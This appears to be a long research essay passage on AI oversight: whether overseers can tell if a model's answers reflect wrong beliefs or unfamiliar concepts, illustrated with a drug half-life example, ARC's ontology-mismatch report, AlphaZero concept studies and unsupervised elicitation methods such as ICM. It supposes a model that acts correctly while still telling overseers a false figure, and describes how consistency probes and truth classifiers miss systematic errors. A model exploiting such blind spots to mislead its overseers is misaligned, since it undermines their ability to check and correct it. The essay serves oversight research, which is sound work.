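Outside overseers often have access only to the finished product, with the publisher's instruction in place, which limits them to the top row. Even with full access, a change from 12 to 6 doesn't show which figure is correct. If overseers can't start a new conversation, they can try to change the model's role within the existing one. Lampinen and colleagues did this in the chakras conversation by adding an exchange in which the user said it was an evaluation and asked for a review, and the model criticised its earlier answers. The direction moved a good part of the way back, but the margin for chakra questions did not become positive again.

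A task with a measurable result can test the half-life. If the overseers have the system set an infusion pump to hold the level at 10 mg per litre, the handbook's half-life of 12 hours leads to half the correct rate, and a blood sample will show that the level is too low. This proves that the figure is wrong, but not that the model is playing a role, because a model that had learned a misprint would fail in the same way. The system might also drop the role for this task alone. It could set the pump to the correct 46 mg an hour, because the task calls for a result in a real patient, and still tell anyone who asks that the half-life is 12 hours. The blood level would then be correct, and the overseers would notice the problem only if they compared the pump rate with the stated half-life.

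Overseers can look for internal signs of a persona without knowing anything about the drug. A model far from the assistant end of the direction described in *The Assistant Axis* is probably playing some other character. But that direction seems to reflect the kinds of character from which the assistant derives, and a learned, helpful author of reference books may be close to them. The overseers could look for a direction specific to 1960s authors, but only if they already suspected such a persona. A truth classifier could also fail. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites evidence that models have a range of directions for truth, from general to subject-specific, rather than a single one. A classifier trained on general facts could therefore be accurate about sound in a vacuum and wrong about the half-life of a drug.

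## A model whose concepts are consistent but differ from ours

A developer trains a model on records from hospital wards where patients receive the drug to lower their blood pressure. The records list the injections, the pressure readings and the nurses' remarks on how much of the drug is left in each patient. The remarks are rough, such as "all of it" straight after an injection, "less than at noon" a few hours later and "hardly any" after three days. Nurses would write the same remarks whether they were thinking of the amount in the blood or of how well the drug still works. To predict the readings, the model has to track how well the drug still works, so it learns to use the words "how much drug is left" for the strength of the effect.

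Suppose the effect is proportional to the square root of the concentration. The effect then halves when the concentration falls to a quarter, because √¼ = ½. The true half-life is 6 hours, so the concentration takes 12 hours to fall to a quarter. When the overseers ask how long it takes until half the drug is left, the model answers 12 hours.

The records also mention that the usual dose of 400 mg produces 10 mg per litre at the start, so the model's scale begins there. For a true concentration of C, its figure is

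m = 10 × √(C/10) = √(10C).

If 10 mg per litre lowers the blood pressure by 20 points, the first day goes as follows:

| Hours after 400 mg | True concentration | Fall in blood pressure | Model's "concentration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 mg/l | 20 points | 10 mg/l |
| 6 | 5 mg/l | 14.1 points | 7.1 mg/l |
| 12 | 2.5 mg/l | 10 points | 5 mg/l |
| 24 | 0.63 mg/l | 5 points | 2.5 mg/l |

The right-hand column contains exactly the concentrations a 12-hour half-life would produce, so the model passes the overseers' single-dose battery. Unlike the model that learned a misprint, it has no false belief about the patients. It predicts every pressure reading correctly, and what it means by "half is left after 12 hours" is true.

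An outside observation can even confirm the wrong answer. Overseers who measure the patient's blood pressure after 12 hours will find half the original effect, as the model led them to expect, although a blood sample would show that only a quarter of the drug remains.

### Adding a second dose

Amounts of a drug add up. If 2.5 mg per litre is left after 12 hours and a nurse injects another 400 mg, the level rises by 10 mg per litre, to 12.5. The model gives 5 as the level before the second injection, so by the same rule it should give 15 afterwards. Instead, it calculates the drug's effect at the new level and answers √125, or 11.2. The overseers can see without a laboratory test that 5 + 10 is not 11.2. A question about a single 800 mg dose would also have exposed the error, because the model would put the starting level at 14.1 instead of 20. The single-dose battery missed it because all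 its questions were about 400 mg doses.

The model's figures consistently follow a different addition rule, in which the squares add up: 5² + 10² ≈ 11.2². With this rule, the model correctly predicts the blood pressure after any series of doses.

The logical probes could not have found this, because logical rules depend only on how a sentence is built, whatever its words refer to. "Either more than half is left, or half or less is left" is true whether the speaker means the drug, its effect or the money in a bank account. A system that uses a word in an odd sense will therefore pass every purely logical probe, as long as it uses that sense consistently. A law of pharmacology, by contrast, holds for some quantities and fails for others, so each law that the overseers add to the battery rules out some of the meanings the model's word might have.

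We can state this exactly for meanings that depend only on the concentration. Let g be the function that maps the true concentration C to the model's figure.

| Rules in the battery | Meanings that pass | Half-life the model can report |
|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | Any g | Any, or none that stays constant |
| Also: after one dose, the figure halves at equal intervals | g(C) = aCᵖ | 6/p hours, for any positive p |
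| Also: the figures for two doses add up | g(C) = aC | 6 hours |

The effect model has p = ½, which gives a half-life of 12 hours. A model with p = 2 would give 3 hours and pass the same probes. Requiring addition to hold leaves only p = 1, and the remaining constant, a, changes the units but not the half-life.

The addition rule does not detect every error. The model that learned the misprint answers 15 after the second dose, as the rule requires, because its figures come from a false half-life and not from the true concentration. A model that counted the drug together with one of its breakdown products would also pass, since twice the drug produces twice the breakdown product. The overseers would need another law to rule out the possibility that the model means this combined quantity.

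### Words that agree until they don't

The nurses' remarks could not steer the model towards the amount in the blood, because both meanings fitted every remark. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how general this problem is. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. If the pattern continues, an emerald first examined in 2031 should be green, but it should also be grue, which would make it blue.

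The date in its definition makes "grue" seem contrived only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Goodman showed this by adding "bleen", for things that are blue if somebody examines them before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" contrived for the same reason. That speaker's statements about emeralds would be consistent, and no emerald would contradict them until 2030.

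Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a long record of use in past predictions, such as "green", over words without one, such as "grue". But that record comes from human speakers. A language model picks up much of it from human texts, whereas a program that learned only by playing chess against itself would not.

People already have a name for the concept "effect". Once somebody suggests that the model's figures might measure the effect, the overseers can test the suggestion and convert the figures with C = m²/10, which turns 5 into the correct 2.5. A different model might track some combination of forty entries in the patient's record that predicts readings well and corresponds to nothing in pharmacology. Its answers could be just as consistent, but nobody would know what concept to suggest.

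### Ontology mismatch

The effect model is a simple case of ontology mismatch because its categories differ from those of its overseers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty in the report by Christiano and colleagues as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and ours.

This problem comes up in the report at the end of a long series of proposed remedies. People can't grade a system's answers about things they don't understand, so one proposal is to improve their understanding. A computer would search possible changes to the human picture of the world for the one that lets people make the best predictions. In the vault example, such a change might teach the guards how transistors fail without changing their concept of a diamond. But in the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted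 it could predict the camera's next image but couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was there.

Christiano and colleagues think this would not necessarily be hopeless. They compare it to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. Working out the program's rules by ordinary science might take humanity tens of thousands of years, but people who had the program might find how it corresponds to everyday objects in a few years, and the correspondence might be obviously right once found. They are still not satisfied, because they want to describe how people would recognise the correct correspondence. A careless search could also produce a human simulator instead.

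The standard illustration is a system that represents the world as atoms while its overseers think in solid objects and liquids. The report calls this a useful picture but not a likely case. It also imagines a system that predicts society from alien principles about memes, without considering what any individual wants or believes. The report's main worry is "messy" mismatches, where the system's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and a person might not recognise them as categories at all. In 2021, it said that large language models already contained a good deal of computation nobody could recognise, which might be familiar thinking in an unfamiliar form or might include some that was truly alien.

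A long translation can also defeat a complexity penalty, which developers might use to favour honest reporting. The reason for the penalty is that an honest reporter only has to look up the answer in the system's own picture. But if that picture consists of fields, the reporter has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, to solid bodies and finally to the number of people in a room. With enough such layers, the honest translation becomes more complex than an imitation of human judgement, and the penalty favours the imitation. Christiano and colleagues did not know how much this matters overall. They put the share of the remaining difficulty that comes from matching ontologies at anything from 5% to 50%.

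### Wrong, or only mistranslated?

The effect model's answer is wrong, even though its beliefs are true and one could argue that the overseers have misunderstood it. The overseers asked for milligrams per litre of blood, and the correct figure does not depend on what the model means by its words.

Whether this matters depends on what people do with the answer. If a doctor wants to know when the patient's blood pressure will start to climb, a model that reports half the drug left after 12 hours, because half the effect is left, works well. But suppose the drug damages the kidneys above 12 mg per litre, and the doctor asks whether a second 400 mg after 12 hours would be safe. The model gives the new peak as 11.2, but the true peak is 12.5. If the patient keeps taking 400 mg every 12 hours, the model's peak levels off at 11.5, which still looks safe, while the true peak levels off at 13.3. The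 model overstates every level below 10 mg per litre, which mostly leads to excessive caution, but it understates every level above 10, where an overdose becomes possible.

The distinction also matters for repairs. If a developer discovers that the half-life is 6 hours and trains the model to change only that answer, the new answer will contradict the model's figure of 5 mg per litre after 12 hours. For the misprint, the right repair is to correct the half-life and everything calculated from it. For the effect model, it is better to leave the beliefs alone and correct the translation by squaring each figure and dividing by 10. That is easy here because the formula is short and already known.

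### Chess concepts that people had to learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. It learned without human games, so it is a natural place to look for concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate concepts from the program and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

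They represented a concept as a direction v in the program's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it had rejected, and looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected one. So the direction v marks something that the chosen continuation has more of than the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Keeping the total size of v's entries small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept includes little that is irrelevant.

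This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of single positions. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

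Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to solve puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for these puzzles, and tried new ones. They received no names or definitions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the calculations | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
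| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think players of this strength do so anyway. The study had no group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero games, which would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts.

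One concept is especially hard to put into words. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move later let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a terrible trade, and keep developing its pieces. In a second puzzle, AlphaZero prepared a pawn sacrifice next to its own king. The researchers describe the concept as something like exploiting weaknesses for long-term aims, but they warn that this description may miss much of it and say it's not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

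*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved valuing space and active pieces over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in another afterwards, where AlphaZero passed up a chance to win back material. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero and humans often have similar concepts but differ in when they apply them. People learn early to develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, habits that AlphaZero doesn't have.

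The experiment supports the view that real systems can have useful concepts for which people have no words. People could also learn some of these concepts from examples alone, which is encouraging. But the filters kept only concepts that the researchers could teach to another neural network. The grandmasters would not have seen a concept too messy to teach, so we can infer little from the results about how common such concepts are.

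### New words for a model's concepts

Chess players can learn from positions, but overseers who question a language model have to use words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that our existing words are part of the problem. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new word would make it clearer that the network's concept only overlaps with ours. By the same reasoning, the drug's overseers would do better to call the model's quantity "left-M" until they find out what it is.

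Hewitt and colleagues also tried to make new words that a model can use. A language model stores every word as a list of numbers. They added one new word to Google's Gemma model and trained only that word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example paired a response to prefer with one to avoid.

Two of the trained words conveyed human concepts to the model. Gemma never kept to a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, when told to "ensure" it, but kept to it much more often when one of them replaced "ensure". The other word meant variety, and it made Gemma's guesses much more varied when the model was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, whereas ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time.

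The researchers trained a third word to stand for whatever Gemma itself scores highly. They had Gemma score several of its own responses to each request, then trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, but when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person would probably have expected a bad recipe. The refusal was informative about Gemma's scoring, because refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. The difference in scores was modest, though, at 3.8 against 3.2 on a scale where Gemma gave most responses a 4.

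These demonstrations are small, and they assume that people and machines have different concepts instead of testing it. Also, overseers who had a word for the effect model's quantity could use it precisely in questions, but they would still have to work out from the answers that the word meant the effect.

### Do capable models converge?

Some researchers expect the differences to shrink as models improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, regardless of their design or whether they learn from text or images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they tested whether different models place the same items close together. One such test lists an item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists.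 *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

The evidence for convergence depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even without real convergence. It corrected for this by comparing each score with what chance would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare whole representations. The models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that the correction itself may have removed the convergence, because it was applied to the best score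 over many layers. It treats the question of global convergence as open.

The drug example shows why agreement on neighbours would not be enough. Suppose one model tracks the drug's concentration and another its effect. Three patients have 2.4, 2.5 and 2.7 mg per litre in their blood, which the second model records as 4.90, 5.00 and 5.20. In both models, the middle patient is closest to the one with the lowest level. If many patients had closely spaced levels, the two models would agree on nearly all neighbours. They would still disagree on distances, because the step from 0.1 to 0.2 mg per litre is about eight times as large on the effect scale as the step from 10 to 10.1. Two models could therefore show the kind of agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues and still give half-lives of 6 and 12 hours.

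Comparisons between models also face Goodman's problem. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others, so any claim of convergence holds only for the inputs tested. It adds that a very permissive definition of "the same" can make a match on a finite sample almost trivial. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may reflect accidental correlations, and suggests examining how models use their representations in actual tasks.

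AlphaZero provides evidence for shared concepts as well as against them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations, although it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. So a system can learn many of our concepts by itself and still have others that grandmasters find unnatural. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the gap between human and machine concepts seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen as machines learn to do things that people can't.

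The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why different minds might share concepts. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable influence on anything far from it. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to predict its effect on its surroundings. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of mind will settle on such summaries because the world makes them useful, and these summaries are roughly the concepts people already use.

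The drug model partly supports this. To predict the blood pressure after two doses, it has to square its figures, add them and take the root, and each square is ten times the true concentration, so its calculations implicitly contain the amount in the blood. Good prediction does not guarantee this, as the model of planetary orbits with its nonsensical force laws showed. But even if every model had the concept of amount, the words "how much drug is left" might not refer to it. Effect is also a natural and useful summary, and nothing in the ward records favored amount.

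### Finding out what a system means

If the overseers suspect two possible meanings, they can choose a case where the two give different answers. The second dose is such a case, and an even clearer one changes only one thing about the patient. Some medicines block another drug's effect without removing the drug from the blood, as naloxone does with opioids. The overseers describe a patient 12 hours after a dose of 400 mg and ask how much of the drug is left. Then they ask what the answer would be if a nurse had just given the patient such a blocker. If the system's concept is the amount in the blood, it should give the same figure both times, even if that figure is wrong. The effect model gives 5 mg per litre the first time and almost 0 the second.

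This needs no laboratory, but someone has to think of the effect as a possible meaning and know what a blocker does. The blocker must also change nothing but the effect. If it sped up the kidneys, the amount in the blood would soon fall too, and a lower figure later on would fit both meanings.

When nobody can name an alternative, the overseers can still look for cases on which two systems disagree. Schut and colleagues found their chess concepts this way, by selecting positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger, chose different moves. Two models of the drug trained on data from different wards might agree about single doses but disagree after a second one. The disagreement would show the overseers which cases to examine, though not what concept either model was using.

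Another approach is to teach the concept to a person and test whether the person can predict the system's answers to new cases. The result also depends on which cases are chosen. A pharmacologist who studies a hundred of the model's answers about single doses of 400 mg will conclude that they are based on a 12-hour half-life, and will predict the next hundred single-dose answers perfectly. But for a second dose, the pharmacologist will predict 15 mg per litre when the model's answer is 11.2. The grandmasters' test has the same limitation, because the researchers divided each concept's puzzles at random between teaching and testing. The players' success showed that they could recognise more puzzles of the same kind, but it did not show that they would agree with AlphaZero in positions unlike any they had studied.

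Researchers with access to the activations can also test a concept by changing it inside the system. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues did this for known chess themes, shifting AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction they had found for each theme. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the direction influenced its choice of move. In the drug model, the overseers could look for the direction that corresponds to "how much drug is left", increase it, and see which predictions change. Doubling the quantity would double the predicted fall in blood pressure if the direction represents the drug's effect, but would raise it by only about 41% (a factor of √2) if it represents the amount in the blood.

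## Whether training for consistency produces such models

An overseer who finds contradictions in a model's answers can train the model until its answers agree. This training needs no answer key, so developers could also use it to improve models in subjects where nobody can grade the answers. But a model trained to be consistent will tend to pass consistency probes whether or not it is correct. Whether it is correct depends on which of the many consistent sets of answers it learns.

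### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a model on labels that the model itself has produced. It starts from a base model and a collection of claims that nobody has marked as true or false. ICM then searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | all the other labelled claims) − number of logical conflicts.

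Wen and colleagues call the sum "mutual predictability". For each term, they show the model all the other claims with their labels and record the probability it gives to the remaining label. The sum is high if the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises, such as "true means that the arithmetic is right". Labelling every claim "true" would also make the sum high, so the score subtracts conflicts, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. The constant α, between 20 and 50 in their experiments, sets the balance between mutual predictability and conflicts.

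A thousand claims allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM therefore gives a few claims (typically eight) random labels and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, preferably an unlabelled one with a logical link to claims that already have labels.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the other labels.
3. If this creates a conflict, try every consistent combination of labels for the conflicting pair and choose the one with the highest score.
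4. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on, so that steps backwards become rarer.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model on the finished labels, or shows them to it as examples.

Consider three claims about the drug whose half-life the model learned from misprinted handbooks: the half-life is 6 hours, the half-life is 12 hours, and half of a dose is left after 12 hours. The only logical rule is that the first two claims cannot both be true. Suppose the model gives a probability of 80% to the labels "false, true, true", 10% to "true, false, false" (the correct labels), 5% to "true, true, true" and 1% to each of the other five combinations.

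The search happens to start with "true" for the 6-hour half-life and "true" for the claim that half the dose is left. It then picks the 12-hour half-life. Given the other two labels, the model finds "true" five times as likely as "false", so ICM marks this claim true as well. Now both half-lives are true, and ICM has to compare the three ways of resolving the conflict:

| 6 hours | 12 hours | Half left after 12 hours | Probability of each label given the other two | Sum of logarithms |
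|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True | 0.94, 0.99, 0.99 | −0.09 |
| True | False | True | 0.50, 0.17, 0.09 | −4.88 |
| False | False | True | 0.50, 0.01, 0.50 | −5.78 |
| *True* | *False* | *False* | *0.91, 0.91, 0.91* | *−0.29* |

It chooses the top row. The two starting labels scored −3.72, so the total has risen and ICM keeps the change. The bottom row shows the correct labels for comparison. They contain no conflict either, and the model can easily predict each from the others, but their score is lower. If the model had learned 6 hours, with the 80% and the 10% exchanged, the correct labels would have had the highest score.

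### Results without human labels

ICM did very well on real tasks. Wen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models judge solutions to school maths problems, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and pairs of chatbot responses. They also had a model guess which of two blog posts was written by a man. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning on different labels.

| Source of the labels | Maths | Misconceptions | Better response | Male author |
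|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Answer key | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |

Contrast-consistent search, which looks for consistency in a model's activations, reached at most 67% on any of the first three tasks. The researchers found their own results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the answers deleted.

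The researchers then trained a whole assistant from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses as better or worse, and trained a reward model on these labels to score responses. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score highly. For comparison, they trained another assistant in the same way with the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. Anthropic's reward model for Claude Opus 4 rated the two about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Because a model did the rating, the comparison shows which responses it scored higher, and these were not necessarily the true ones.

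ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. They conclude that ICM can draw out only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning concepts it readily applies.

In another test, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models shown ICM's labels did substantially better than models shown the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are probably systematic, and consistency probes tend to miss systematic errors.

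### Cheaper methods and larger training sets

Much of this success doesn't require ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, gave a base model a few examples with random labels, which convey only what the task looks like. That alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between the untrained model and one shown correct labels. They then fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples for the next round, which they call bootstrapping, and between rounds they removed logical conflicts. This closed 83 to 100% of the gap with examples in the prompt, and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning. Bootstrapping was also much faster. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with the larger Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

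The results did not hold when the researchers increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Training on correct labels then raised accuracy by about another 10 percentage points. The methods without labels improved less, usually not at all, and some runs fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues think a large training run teaches the model something new, whereas training for consistency only brings out what it has already learned.

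They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code, the accuracy of its labels for chatbot responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. A developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop. The result on misconceptions has a further weakness, because its rule for logical conflicts used the answer key. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were right or both were wrong. A model that correctly labelled one obviously false answer could therefore label several others correctly without evaluating them.

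### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns. ICM's sum differs only in predicting each answer from all the others instead of just the earlier ones. The terms of χ add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits it takes to write the answers down in the code that suits the model best. For the three claims about the drug, the false picture has a probability of 80% and takes 0.3 bits, while the correct one takes 3.3.

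A preference for short descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, or protection against overfitting (fitting the known cases with a rule that fails on new ones). Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the accuracy of a learner who extends some correct answers to other questions. The limit is highest when P diverges as little as possible from D, the distribution that the correct answers come from. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the pretrained model approximates D well. Qiu and colleagues argue that this model is the best approximation anyone can get, because it has learned from the largest sample.

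They acknowledge that a method with the best lower limit in the worst case may still perform worse than other methods in ordinary cases, and they have not run the comparison. It is also only a conjecture that maximising coherence alone, as ICM does, is equivalent to combining it with known answers.

They discuss the objection that the search might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so many facts that most coherent falsehoods would contradict them and score poorly. This is a good reply to the conspiracy theory but not to the misprint, which contradicts almost nothing in the training data. P approximates what people have written, and D describes what is true. The two differ when all the texts about a subject go back to one mistaken source, and the guarantee is weakest in those cases.

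An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports the more optimistic view. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related maths problems honestly, and then write solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored solutions one at a time. But the honest solutions in a group made one another more predictable, and a score based on this mutual predictability identified them better than the individual scores did. Qiu and colleagues infer that making a falsehood plausible in many related contexts amounts to being truthful. The handbook model is a counterexample, because textbook authors had already calculated the related figures from the misprint.

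In another experiment, they applied their method to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 school maths problems at a time. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. In early trials, the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers generated half of its new answers without the accumulated examples.

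### Cues that are easier to find than truth

The standard tests may overstate how well all these methods work, because truth is usually the most noticeable difference between the claims. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests where other differences are also noticeable. They tried prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and several activation classifiers. They trained some classifiers without labels and others on labelled easy questions, hoping these would generalize to hard ones. They did not test ICM or any fine-tuning.

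In the first test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. They added a cue to one solution at random, so the cue contained no information about which was correct.

| Cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a professor who gives the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
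| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so a method that uses no labels is more likely to find it instead of truth.

They also used political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, as it should. Nearly all of them did the same when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. Comparing these labels with each other would not have revealed the mistake.

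The exceptions were ensembles, which combine many classifiers in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. The successful ones used the directions in which the activations varied most, and weighted each classifier by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on easy labelled questions. But the same ensembles failed on a set of comments from news sites, where the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit but the labels were for toxicity. Only bootstrapping worked on that set. Training one classifier on both easy labels and unlabelled hard questions also helped in some tests, but no method was reliable in all of them.

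### Questions with no correct answer

Overseers would also like to know when a model has no good grounds for an answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores and the opinions something in between. They measured this with

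relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var is the variance, G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, and X for an equal mixture of maths and opinions. If the opinions all score near the average for maths, the result is close to 100%. If their scores spread out exactly as those for maths do, it is 50%.

Every method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, was about as confident of political opinions as of arithmetic. Some of the classifiers had only learned to distinguish maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues report in a post about the study that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

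The researchers acknowledge that these mixtures are artificial, and the Llama models date from 2024. Their main warning does not depend on either fact. People most need such methods where they don't have the correct answers, so they cannot test the methods there. A method could do well on every benchmark while its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

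A more direct way to train for consistency is to sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the model for giving it. This is one form of test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from the questions it has to answer. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 60% of the samples and each round of training doubles its odds. Its share then rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96%. A correct answer that starts at 60% rises in the same way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 under this reward, whether or not the answer is true.

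In practice, accuracy has gone both ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran the standard method on five small models. A selection of their results:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Olympiad-style maths (AIME 2025) | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Mixed maths (MATH-500) | 40.3% | 57.4% |
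| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Mixed maths (MATH-500) | 50.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Maths questions from MMLU-Pro | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olympiad-style maths (AIME 2025) | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Maths questions from MMLU-Pro | 43.5% | Collapsed |

Part of the difference comes from how often the majority is right. For a question with two possible answers, let γ be the distance between ½ and the probability that the model answers correctly. Wang and colleagues show that the probability that the majority of m samples differs from the model's more likely answer is at most e^(−2mγ²). A model that is right 70% of the time therefore has a wrong majority among 33 samples in at most 7% of cases. A model that is right only 30% of the time has a correct majority in at most 7% of cases, and in at most 0.03% with 101 samples. When a model is usually wrong,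 more sampling makes a wrong majority more certain, and Wang and colleagues conclude that in general nobody can detect this without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

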